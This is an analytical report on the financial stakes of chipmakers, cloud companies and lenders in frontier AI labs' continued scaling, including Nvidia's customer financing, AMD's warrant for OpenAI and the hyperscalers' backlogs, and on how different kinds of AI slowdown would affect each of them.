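# Suppliers and Financiers of Frontier AI Labs: Their Stake in Continued Scaling and Whether They Would Resist a Slowdown

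## Who supplies the frontier labs, and what counts as a slowdown

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They have advanced largely by scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power (compute) both to train models and to run them. Running a finished model to answer users or do work is called inference. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from other companies, which have bought chips, put up buildings, signed power contracts and borrowed money expecting the labs to keep wanting more.

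In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Such a slowdown would also affect the labs' suppliers. The effect on each supplier would depend on its place in the supply chain and on what exactly slowed down.

### One dollar down the chain

The money Anthropic spends on compute goes first to a cloud company, which rents out AI chips housed in data centers. The largest of these companies are the hyperscalers, which are very large and diversified, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and have little other business. Both kinds of company pay for their equipment long before the lab pays for using it. According to South (2026), in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI*, a hyperscaler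 that doubles its capital spending commits to land, power and chips years before they bring in any revenue.

Part of the dollar goes to a chipmaker. Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, according to the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that just over half of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 came from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. Many of the chips reach these buyers through server manufacturers, which build them into machines. Google and Amazon also design their own chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A chipmaker is generally paid around the time of delivery, sooner than most others in the chain, but it has to reserve factory capacity and memory from its suppliers months ahead. Nvidia also invests in some of its customers.

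Another part pays for the building. Some cloud companies build their own data centers, while others lease them from a developer, who provides space with power and cooling already in place. Oracle leases on a large scale. Epoch AI notes that Oracle told investors the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes to computing equipment, not land and facilities. The developers it leases from therefore had to buy the land, get the permits, arrange a grid connection and put up the building, and do most of this before any rent came in.

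Data center developers usually build with borrowed money. The lender pays out at the start and is repaid over years, as long as the tenant keeps paying rent. Lenders now finance chips as well as buildings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging in June 2026. A company set up for the deal would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, and the chip company Broadcom would help protect some of the lenders if the chips' resale value fell. At that point, the parties had not publicly confirmed that the deal had closed.

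The electric utility comes last. To supply a large new customer, it may first have to build substations, transmission lines or whole power plants. It recovers the cost through customers' bills over decades. The money for construction therefore moves in roughly the opposite order to Anthropic's dollar. The utility, the lender and the developer have to commit early and for a long time, based on demand that they do not control and learn about only second- or third-hand.

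### Why the contracts outlast the chips

These companies protect themselves with long contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that it has such contracts with three cloud companies, and that Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110.0 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a data center that opens late also delays payment. All its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion and stretch to 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.

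A lab's spending commitment is part of a cloud company's backlog, the contracted revenue that the company has not yet earned, which company accounts report as "remaining performance obligations". Anthropic's own backlog is far smaller, about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic is bound to its own commitments for years.

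A building and its power supply can last for decades, and a lender wants a tenant committed for long enough to repay the loan. The lab accepts a long term because chips and power are scarce and it wants to secure them. The chips age much faster. Meta planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024. By January 2025, according to Epoch AI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each reportedly ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks of the next generation, Blackwell. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) treat this as a central problem of the business. They compare AI servers to expensive factory machinery that has to produce as much as possible before it becomes obsolete, while competition and newer chips keep pushing down the price of its output.

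A lab's plans change faster still. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and a company growing that fast cannot know how much compute it will want in 2030, let alone 2045. Under take-or-pay terms, the lab carries the risk that its needs will change before the payments end, for as long as it can pay. If it cannot, the loss moves to the cloud company and from there perhaps to the developer, the lender and the utility. Any of these could be left with a stranded asset, meaning a plant, building or machine that loses its value early because the expected demand does not come.

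Some large contracts bind less tightly. Willison (2026) quotes a filing by SpaceX, the owner of the AI developer xAI, on its agreement to supply Anthropic with compute. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, for a total of more than $40 billion, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Only three months of fees, or $3.75 billion, is therefore committed at any one time. A supplier's exposure depends at least as much on the exit terms as on the contract's total value.

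Suppliers also provide vendor financing, meaning investments, loans or guarantees that make a customer's purchases possible. For example, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, and that it has since offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. Amazon thus has money at stake in Anthropic as a seller, a part-owner and a lender.

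### From Microsoft's first billion to 2026

The pattern goes back to 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in a deal that, according to Contrary Research, also covered supercomputing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's investment later grew to a widely reported total of about $13 billion. Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, when its cloud arm became Anthropic's "primary cloud and training partner". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) traces both relationships and describes a loop in which the cloud company invests in the lab and the lab spends the money on the investor's cloud.

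In 2025 the purchases outgrew the investments. In September, the press reported that a contract between OpenAI and Oracle was worth $300 billion over about five years. In October, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Anthropic's obligations, which it disclosed in October and November 2026, are larger than those two commitments combined.

Construction has grown to match. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is an upper bound on the largest cloud companies' AI spending, since Amazon's share includes warehouses and Meta builds largely for its own use. Even so, most of the four can't pay for their investments out of current income. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that,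 among these companies and SpaceX, only Microsoft generated more cash from its operations in the third quarter than it spent on capital investment.

### Four kinds of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI. The word covers at least four measures, and one could ruin a supplier that another would barely affect.

| Kind | What it limits | What can carry on | Who could order it |
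|---|---|---|---|
| Capability pacing | How fast models improve | Buying and using as much compute as before | One lab, several labs together, or a government |
| Training pause | Training of new frontier models | Use of existing models | One lab, several labs together, or a government |
| Compute cap | Computing power that a lab or a training run may use | Training and inference below the limit | One lab for itself, several labs together, or a government |
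| Construction halt | Building of new data centers | Use of existing data centers | A national, state or local government |

In September, Amodei asked for capability pacing. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Pacing need not reduce demand for chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a lab that uses 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable and 19% for serving customers. Under the proposed plan, the lab's total compute stays the same, but the research share falls to 19%, the customer share rises to 51%, and the rest of the freed compute goes to safety research and misuse filters. The paper proposes capping the research share at 15% from January 2027, and roughly estimates that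 this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. This is not a compute cap in the sense used in the table, because a lab could obey it and keep buying more chips every year.

However, there would have to be enough demand for all that extra inference. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts all of its compute and infrastructure costs for the same period at 55% of revenue, or about $9 billion, so the two evidently count different things. On either count, Anthropic spent more than twice as much on research as on serving customers. To shift most of its research compute to inference, it would have to multiply its sales or cut prices until customers used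 the capacity.

Labs could also set the pace by a property of their models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that reached a limit before its milestone would have to hold back its next model, and capability pacing would then start to resemble a training pause.

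Anthropic has already chosen to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the decision on November 30. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes it as pacing and rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international agreement. A six-week delay in pretraining doesn't change Anthropic's minimum payments to suppliers, whereas an open-ended pause would put their next round of contracts in doubt.

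A compute cap affects purchases more directly, but how much depends on what it covers. A cap on a single training run still lets a lab fill its data centers with smaller runs and inference, while a cap on all the compute a lab uses limits its orders.

A construction halt affects developers, builders and utilities first. Local governments can order one, but labs cannot. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the interviewer calls the growing opposition to data centers a big election-year issue. An analyst there distinguishes capacity that a lab has under contract from capacity that has its power and permits and is running, and this difference matters for all of these contracts.

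Whether a slowdown lasts also depends on who orders it. A lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to rivals that are rarely more than a few months behind. Labs that slow down together avoid that risk, but competition law may limit how they coordinate. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A government can bind every lab in its territory, which also makes it the most obvious target for any supplier that wants to prevent a slowdown.

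### When a shared stake becomes a bloc

The suppliers' shared stake in continued scaling does not by itself make them a bloc opposed to a slowdown. A bloc is a set of firms that know they share an interest and act together on it, and to matter it also needs some means of pressure.

Firms may not be aware of their stake in a slowdown. A utility whose managers have never heard of pretraining loss may see no threat in a limit based on it, even if the limit would eventually reduce demand for its power. Coordination is harder, because many of these firms compete with one another. Separate complaints about the same bill do not amount to coordination, and joint lobbying or an agreed position would be better evidence of it. A firm might apply pressure by lobbying, donating, threatening to invest elsewhere, or using its contracts and loans to influence a lab. Owning part of the lab does not necessarily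 give it more influence. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describe a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held primarily by "strategic business partners", while a company controlled by the founders is to have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

For each kind of slowdown, we therefore need to ask separately which suppliers and financiers would lose enough to resist it, whether they would resist together, and whether they could change what a government or a lab decides. The answers may well differ. For example, chipmakers and developers could unite against a compute cap but have no objection to capability pacing, as long as the labs kept buying.

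## Nvidia and AMD: chipmakers that finance their own customers

Nvidia sells most of the chips on which frontier labs train and run their models, and it increasingly helps its customers pay for them. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data center products brought in $107.6 billion of that, or 93%. A lasting fall in demand for AI computing would therefore hurt nearly its whole business. The frontier labs' share of this demand is harder to determine, because they mostly use chips that someone else has bought.

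### Who buys the chips

Nvidia divides its data center revenue between hyperscale customers, who spent $60.1 billion in the October quarter, and all other buyers, who spent $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The other buyers include neoclouds, industrial companies and national AI projects, and their purchases had nearly tripled in a year. They accounted for 45% of data center revenue in the July quarter and 44% in the October quarter, less than the share of about half that Estrada (2026) gave in August in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*.

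The distinction between the two groups is imprecise. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, so a chip that Nvidia sells to a neocloud may serve a hyperscaler's customers. During the July quarter, Nvidia moved one company from one group to the other because that company's business model had changed.

Nvidia's quarterly reports also show how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers. Nvidia (2026) disclosed that one direct customer accounted for 16% of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter ended July 26, 2026. Over the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue. Unpaid bills were more concentrated, with five customers owing 70% of the $63.1 billion due to Nvidia at the end of the quarter and the largest of them owing 22%.

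On these figures, Nvidia's dependence on its biggest customers seems to be easing. In the same quarter of 2025, two direct customers made up 23% and 16% of revenue, and Nvidia reported a single customer at 22% for all of fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026. Yet The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* describes sales that depend increasingly on a handful of buyers, some of which may cut back over time. Both can be true because Nvidia's direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies.

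If OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Nvidia may have sold those chips to a Taiwanese manufacturer that built them into servers and sold the servers to Microsoft. Nvidia would then count the manufacturer as a direct customer and Microsoft as an indirect one. OpenAI may not appear in either count, because it bought no hardware. Nvidia's sales to direct customers headquartered in Taiwan were $27.0 billion in the July quarter, three times the figure a year earlier. Taiwan has no hyperscaler of its own, but many of the companies that assemble AI servers are based there.

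The percentages can therefore be misleading in either direction, because one manufacturer's share may combine orders from several cloud companies, and a cloud company may spread its orders over several manufacturers. Nvidia says that some unnamed indirect customers each account for 10% or more of its revenue. It also estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia does not name the company or disclose the amount.

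In August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year would come from the AI labs "for which we expect to leverage our balance sheet" (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026), meaning those whose purchases Nvidia expects to support with its own money or credit. Fortune (2026) reported the figure as the share from AI labs, without that limit. Kress said the rest would go to customers that have investment-grade credit (debt that rating agencies consider relatively safe) or are backed by a company that does. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have such credit and rent computing power to frontier labs, so a quarter is better read as a minimum for Nvidia's dependence on the labs.

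### How Nvidia helps customers buy

Labs and neoclouds want more chips than they can finance on their own credit. Nvidia's July report describes them as having strong demand but being unable to secure long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing. Nvidia expects the large cloud companies to keep arranging their own land, power and buildings, so its support goes mainly to the customers with the weakest credit.

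Nvidia also has a competitive reason to finance its customers. The hyperscalers buy its chips while designing their own, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that Nvidia is deliberately building up neoclouds and government projects as alternative customers. If a neocloud can pay, it is a safer customer when it has neither the money nor the desire to design its own chips.

The simplest form of support is buying shares in a lab, which can then spend the money on computing power. By August 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Announcements are a poor guide to the amounts invested. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Two months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Yet its total investment in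 frontier labs by August 2026 was less than half the maximum in the OpenAI letter.

Kress called the nearly $50 billion a small fraction of the free cash flow that Nvidia expected over the same period. But in the first half of the fiscal year, Nvidia spent a total of $42.4 billion on shares for its portfolio, more than half of the $74.4 billion that its operations brought in. Gains on shares, mostly unrealized, added $23.7 billion to pre-tax income in that half-year, a sixth of the total.

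Nvidia also owns stakes in neoclouds. It had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in them, according to a count by The Information that Parekh cites. Lenders usually finance only part of the cost of chips and data centers, and Nvidia's equity helps cover the rest. Nvidia has supported Firmus, an Australian neocloud, in several ways. It took part in Firmus's last three funding rounds, and in June it agreed to backstop the company's purchase of server racks worth an estimated $15 billion. When Firmus withdrew its stock market listing in October, Nvidia entered talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more.

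With a lease guarantee, Nvidia pays nothing at the start. It promises to cover certain payments to a landlord if the tenant defaults, which makes the landlord more willing to build and its lenders more willing to finance the project. Nvidia's guarantees for neoclouds came to at most $3.5 billion in July, and the tenants had put $712 million in escrow against them.

The guarantee for OpenAI is thirty times larger, at up to $105 billion. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee specified parts of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy plans about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. The guarantee takes effect in stages as each of nine data centers opens, and Nvidia expects the first to open in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. The leases run for 20 years, and the maximum payment shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. The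 guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from its newest generation, Vera Rubin, at $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, filling the campus once would bring in about $170 billion, and the building should outlast several generations of chips. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia can take over a lease, have the landlord look for another tenant or start a sale. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it may be slow to do so after defaulting on its rent.

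Nvidia also promises to rent computing capacity that a neocloud can't sell. The neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to pay for part of the data center whether or not it uses it, typically for six years. If the neocloud finds a customer who will pay more, it can sell the capacity to them instead, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. Nvidia also receives a share of the neocloud's revenue above the guaranteed minimum. Kress told investors that Nvidia would "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent. By the end of July, these commitments totaled $36 billion. If demand for computing power fell, Nvidia would have to pay for capacity it might not need while losing its share of the rent.

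Finally, Nvidia has signed $20 billion of data center leases that it intends to transfer to other companies. The leases run for about fifteen years, and Nvidia will owe the rent on any it can't transfer.

### What Nvidia has signed and what it has only announced

These sums involve very different degrees of commitment. The table gives the position in July and August 2026.

| Arrangement | Amount | Status | When it would cost Nvidia money |
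|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in labs, neoclouds and other companies | $99 billion | Already in Nvidia's portfolio | When their value falls |
| Further share purchases | $25 billion | Signed, with conditions | When the conditions are met |
| Lease guarantees for neoclouds | Up to $3.5 billion | Signed | When a tenant defaults |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio leases | Up to $105 billion | Signed, starting in stages from fiscal 2029 | When OpenAI defaults |
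| Promises to rent neocloud capacity | $36 billion | Signed | When other customers don't take the capacity |
| Leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | Signed, terms yet to begin | When nobody takes them over |
| Credit support for another frontier lab | Nearly 2 gigawatts, no sum given | Announced | Depends on the final terms |
| Financing platforms with investment firms | More than $500 billion of outside capital | Preliminary agreements | Only if Nvidia chooses to support part of a project |

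The Information's October 2026 article "Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds" counted up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments, plus the $7 billion or more in shares. The $164.5 billion matches the sum of four items in Nvidia's July report: $3.5 billion and $105 billion of guarantees, $36 billion of capacity promises and $20 billion of leases. The headline is wrong to name only neoclouds, since nearly two-thirds of the $164.5 billion supports OpenAI's leases in Ohio. Nvidia would owe the full amount only if every supported customer failed after all the buildings had opened and nobody else wanted the space, so the total is not an expected loss.

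By November, Nvidia's supply commitments had grown much more than its support for customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported total commitments to suppliers and customers of $540 billion, of which $390 billion was for supply. The remaining amount, roughly $150 billion, is close to The Information's count, though the two figures may not include the same items.

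Nvidia could bear heavy losses on this support. Its operating income was $77.5 billion in the October quarter, so the full $164.5 billion equals a little over two quarters of operating income at that rate. In a general slump, though, operating income would shrink too.

### A bet on demand three years ahead

Nvidia has to reserve factory capacity and memory from its suppliers, and it now commits to some of these purchases years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion by November. Of the July total, $92 billion was due by the end of January 2027, and most of the rest in the following two fiscal years. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), Kress told investors on the November call that the supply agreements ran through the end of the decade.

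Nvidia's cost of revenue was about $29 billion at the October quarter's rate. If sales stayed level, the commitments would cover more than three years of such costs. They make sense only if sales keep growing fast, which Nvidia expects. In November it raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%.

Nvidia's accounts show no comparable volume of long-term sales contracts. In July, its contracts of more than a year had only $3.2 billion of revenue left to recognize, nearly all of it already billed. This figure omits shorter contracts, which can be very large. Still, a cloud company that buys chips for Anthropic has years of contracted payments, whereas Nvidia owes its suppliers money for chips that customers have mostly not yet committed to buy on similar terms.

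Nvidia has some room to adjust. In some cases, it can cancel or reschedule supply before placing firm orders, though changes may cost extra. Some of the parts will also fit more than one generation of chips. Kress described the growth forecast in August as limited by supply, with customers' forecasts pointing to even faster growth. If that is right, a modest fall in demand would shorten the waiting list before it reduced Nvidia's sales.

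Nvidia has already lost demand to government action on a small scale. After the United States began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, demand for the chip fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, which it could easily absorb. A worldwide limit on the computing power of frontier labs would affect far more than one product in one country, and Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are now much larger. In the July report, Nvidia warns investors that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand differs from its expectations. It also lists government action, permitting delays and community opposition among the factors that could prevent data centers from being built or used.

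### One loop in round numbers

In a simplified example, Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in a lab. The lab uses the cash to rent computing power from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on Nvidia's systems. The rest covers the cloud company's buildings, power, staff and profit. If Nvidia's costs are about a quarter of revenue, as they were in the October quarter, it makes a gross profit of $4.5 billion on the sale. Nvidia has then recovered $4.5 billion of its $10 billion after costs, and it still owns the shares. It has also guaranteed $5 billion of the lab's rent to get the data center built.

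If the lab grows, Nvidia gains in several ways. The cloud company places another order, the shares Nvidia holds rise in value, and nobody calls on the guarantee. Investors may also value the lab more highly because it has secured so much computing power, which helps it raise money for the next purchase.

Suppose that demand falls and the lab runs out of money. The cloud company cancels its next $6 billion order, for which Nvidia has already promised to buy $1.5 billion of parts. Nvidia loses another $5 billion when the shares it holds fall by half. The landlord calls on the guarantee, which could cost Nvidia up to $5 billion more over the following years. In total, Nvidia could be up to $16 billion worse off than it had planned, whereas with an ordinary customer it would have lost only the order. If Nvidia can sell the same systems to another buyer and find another tenant, it avoids most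 of these losses, but not the loss on the shares.

### The argument over circular financing

Critics call this arrangement "circular financing" because some of Nvidia's money returns to it as revenue. They worry that it makes demand look stronger than it is and links losses that would otherwise be separate. Tunguz (2026) points out that hyperscale revenue grew 13% quarter over quarter in July, compared with 25% for other buyers, and argues that Nvidia is funding the buyers who make up for the slower hyperscale growth. Tunguz cites as evidence longer payment terms, which raised the average collection time from 45 to 60 days, and $581 billion in supply commitments, guarantees, leases and shares.

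Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the July report, the longer payment terms went to investment-grade customers making large purchases, so they don't explain how neoclouds with poor credit paid for their chips. The $581 billion also includes Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers as well as those to its customers, and only the customer commitments can create circular revenue.

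The share purchases also can't account for most of Nvidia's sales so far. In the first nine months of the fiscal year, its revenue was about $294 billion. Even if all of its nearly $50 billion investment in frontier labs had come back as chip sales in that time, it would have made up only about a sixth of the total. The guarantees could support much larger sales, but mostly in the future, since the first of the Ohio data centers isn't due to open before 2028.

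Kress herself raised the charge of circular financing on the August call. She said the labs have real and rapidly growing customer demand but lack the decades-long contracts and investment-grade financing they would need to secure data centers on their own. She also said that independent lenders still assess each neocloud project on its merits and that Nvidia makes no loans. She considers Nvidia's risk "limited" because the chips can go to another customer if one fails. Parekh adds that the commitments would not all fall due at once, even if large cloud customers defaulted.

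The claim about independent lenders is only partly convincing. Kress said that Nvidia's minimum guarantee "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project", so the lenders are judging a project whose risk Nvidia has already reduced. In October, Firmus and Lambda, two neoclouds that Nvidia supports, withdrew or postponed their listings as investors sold the shares of other neoclouds. Nvidia's talks with Firmus followed, which also suggests that Nvidia steps in when outside investors hold back.

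Her point about moving chips to other customers is stronger, as long as only some customers are in trouble. Computing power is scarce, so a cloud company that lost one lab as a tenant could probably find another. Finding a new tenant would be much harder if a compute cap applied to every frontier lab at once, because the most obvious replacements would be under the same cap. Capability pacing would not necessarily have this effect, so Nvidia's financing of its customers gives it a particular reason to care which kind of slowdown a government or a group of labs might choose.

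### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, helped a lab buy its chips in a different way. In October 2025, AMD and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would deploy six gigawatts of AMD's AI chips over several years. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each, or $1.6 million in total.

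OpenAI earns the right to buy the shares in stages. It can buy the first batch once AMD delivers the first gigawatt of chips, and later batches as its purchases grow toward six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of rising targets, up to $600 for the last batch, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions.

The warrant's value depends heavily on AMD's share price. All 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion at $200, roughly the price just after the announcement, and $96 billion at $600, the highest target. If AMD earned, say, $15 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would pay $90 billion for all six gigawatts, so at $600 its shares would in effect slightly more than cover the cost of the chips. AMD's other shareholders would bear that cost by owning a smaller part of the company, but each of their shares would by then be worth three times as much as in October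 2025.

AMD and OpenAI planned to start on the first gigawatt, using AMD's MI450 chips, in the second half of 2026. On that timetable, deliveries by December could have covered only the first part of the agreement, and OpenAI would not yet have earned the batches of shares that depend on later purchases.

This deal is also circular, but a slump would affect it differently. If OpenAI stopped buying, AMD would lose the expected sales and could be left with chips or factory capacity it had ordered for them, but it would not have to hand over the unearned shares. Nvidia's guarantees, by contrast, cost it little while OpenAI prospers but could cost it a great deal if OpenAI fails.

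The warrant also gives OpenAI a stake in continued scaling. OpenAI earns more AMD shares by buying more chips, and a higher AMD share price unlocks further batches and raises the value of earlier ones. Capability pacing would not reduce that reward if OpenAI kept to its planned purchases, but a compute cap low enough to delay them would deprive it of shares as well as computing power.

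## Microsoft, Amazon and Google: suppliers, investors and competitors at once

Microsoft, Amazon and Google buy chips from Nvidia and rent much of the computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic under long contracts of a kind Nvidia mostly lacks. Each also owns part of at least one of those labs, sells its own AI models and designs chips that compete with Nvidia's. A slowdown at a lab could therefore cost one of these companies money as a supplier and shareholder while helping it as a competitor.

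### Contracts and shares

In January 2026, Microsoft reported a commercial backlog of $625 billion. About 45% of it, roughly $280 billion, came from OpenAI, mostly through the $250 billion Azure deal of October 2025. By the end of September 2026 the backlog was $677 billion, 73% more than a year earlier, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. It had been $678 billion in June, so over the summer Microsoft signed about as much new business as it delivered. If OpenAI has made no new commitments since January and has used up its existing commitment at roughly the rate it pays Microsoft, it still accounts for about $255 billion, a little under 40% of the total. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $44.9 billion makes up another 7%.

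Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion is 19% of it. OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of AWS services in November 2025 and another $100 billion in February 2026. Together the two labs may account for a little over 40% of AWS's backlog, about the same share as at Microsoft.

Google Cloud's backlog has grown fastest, from $155 billion in September 2025, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025), to $513.9 billion by June 2026. Part of the increase is because Google's parent company, Alphabet, began to include contracts of a year or less. Anthropic's minimum of $121.3 billion equals about 24% of the June figure. OpenAI also rents capacity from Google, but neither company has published the amount.

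The three companies' shares in the labs are worth about as much as some of these contracts. When Anthropic listed on November 19, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Together they had invested roughly $51 billion. Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all. It can convert them only while its stake is no higher than 12%, a limit it chose not to waive.

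Microsoft, by contrast, is more heavily invested in OpenAI. It owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI but had committed only $5 billion to Anthropic by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It later joined a private sale of shares alongside the listing. Amazon now has money in both labs, since it announced in February that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it subject to conditions.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
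|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog, September 2025 | $392 billion | $200 billion | $155 billion |
| Latest backlog | $677 billion (September 2026) | About $578 billion (September 2026) | $513.9 billion (June 2026) |
| OpenAI's part | About 45% in January 2026, perhaps just under 40% now | Up to $138 billion | Unpublished |
| Anthropic's minimum | $44.9 billion | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Stake in OpenAI | Roughly 25% | Investment of up to $50 billion | None known |
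| Stake in Anthropic | $5 billion commitment, plus shares from the private sale | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Effect on reported profit | Gain of $0.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter | Gains of $62.9 billion in nine months, mostly from Anthropic | Unrealized gain of $117 billion |

The last row reflects accounting rules as much as how the labs are doing. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, so it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses and ignores most changes in OpenAI's market value. The stake reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter and added $207 million a year later, when Microsoft earned $36.6 billion in total. Amazon and Google revalue their Anthropic shares whenever a new price becomes available. Until November, that was mainly when Anthropic raised money. Anthropic now has a daily share price, so a slowdown that worried its investors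 would probably affect Amazon's and Google's profits in the same quarter.

### The same contracts from Anthropic's side

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion eight days later. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for $276.2 billion, or 31%.

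| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
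| All others | $619.2 billion | To 2045 | | Various |

The averages add up to about $34 billion a year across the three companies. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so these minimums equal about half of its current sales.

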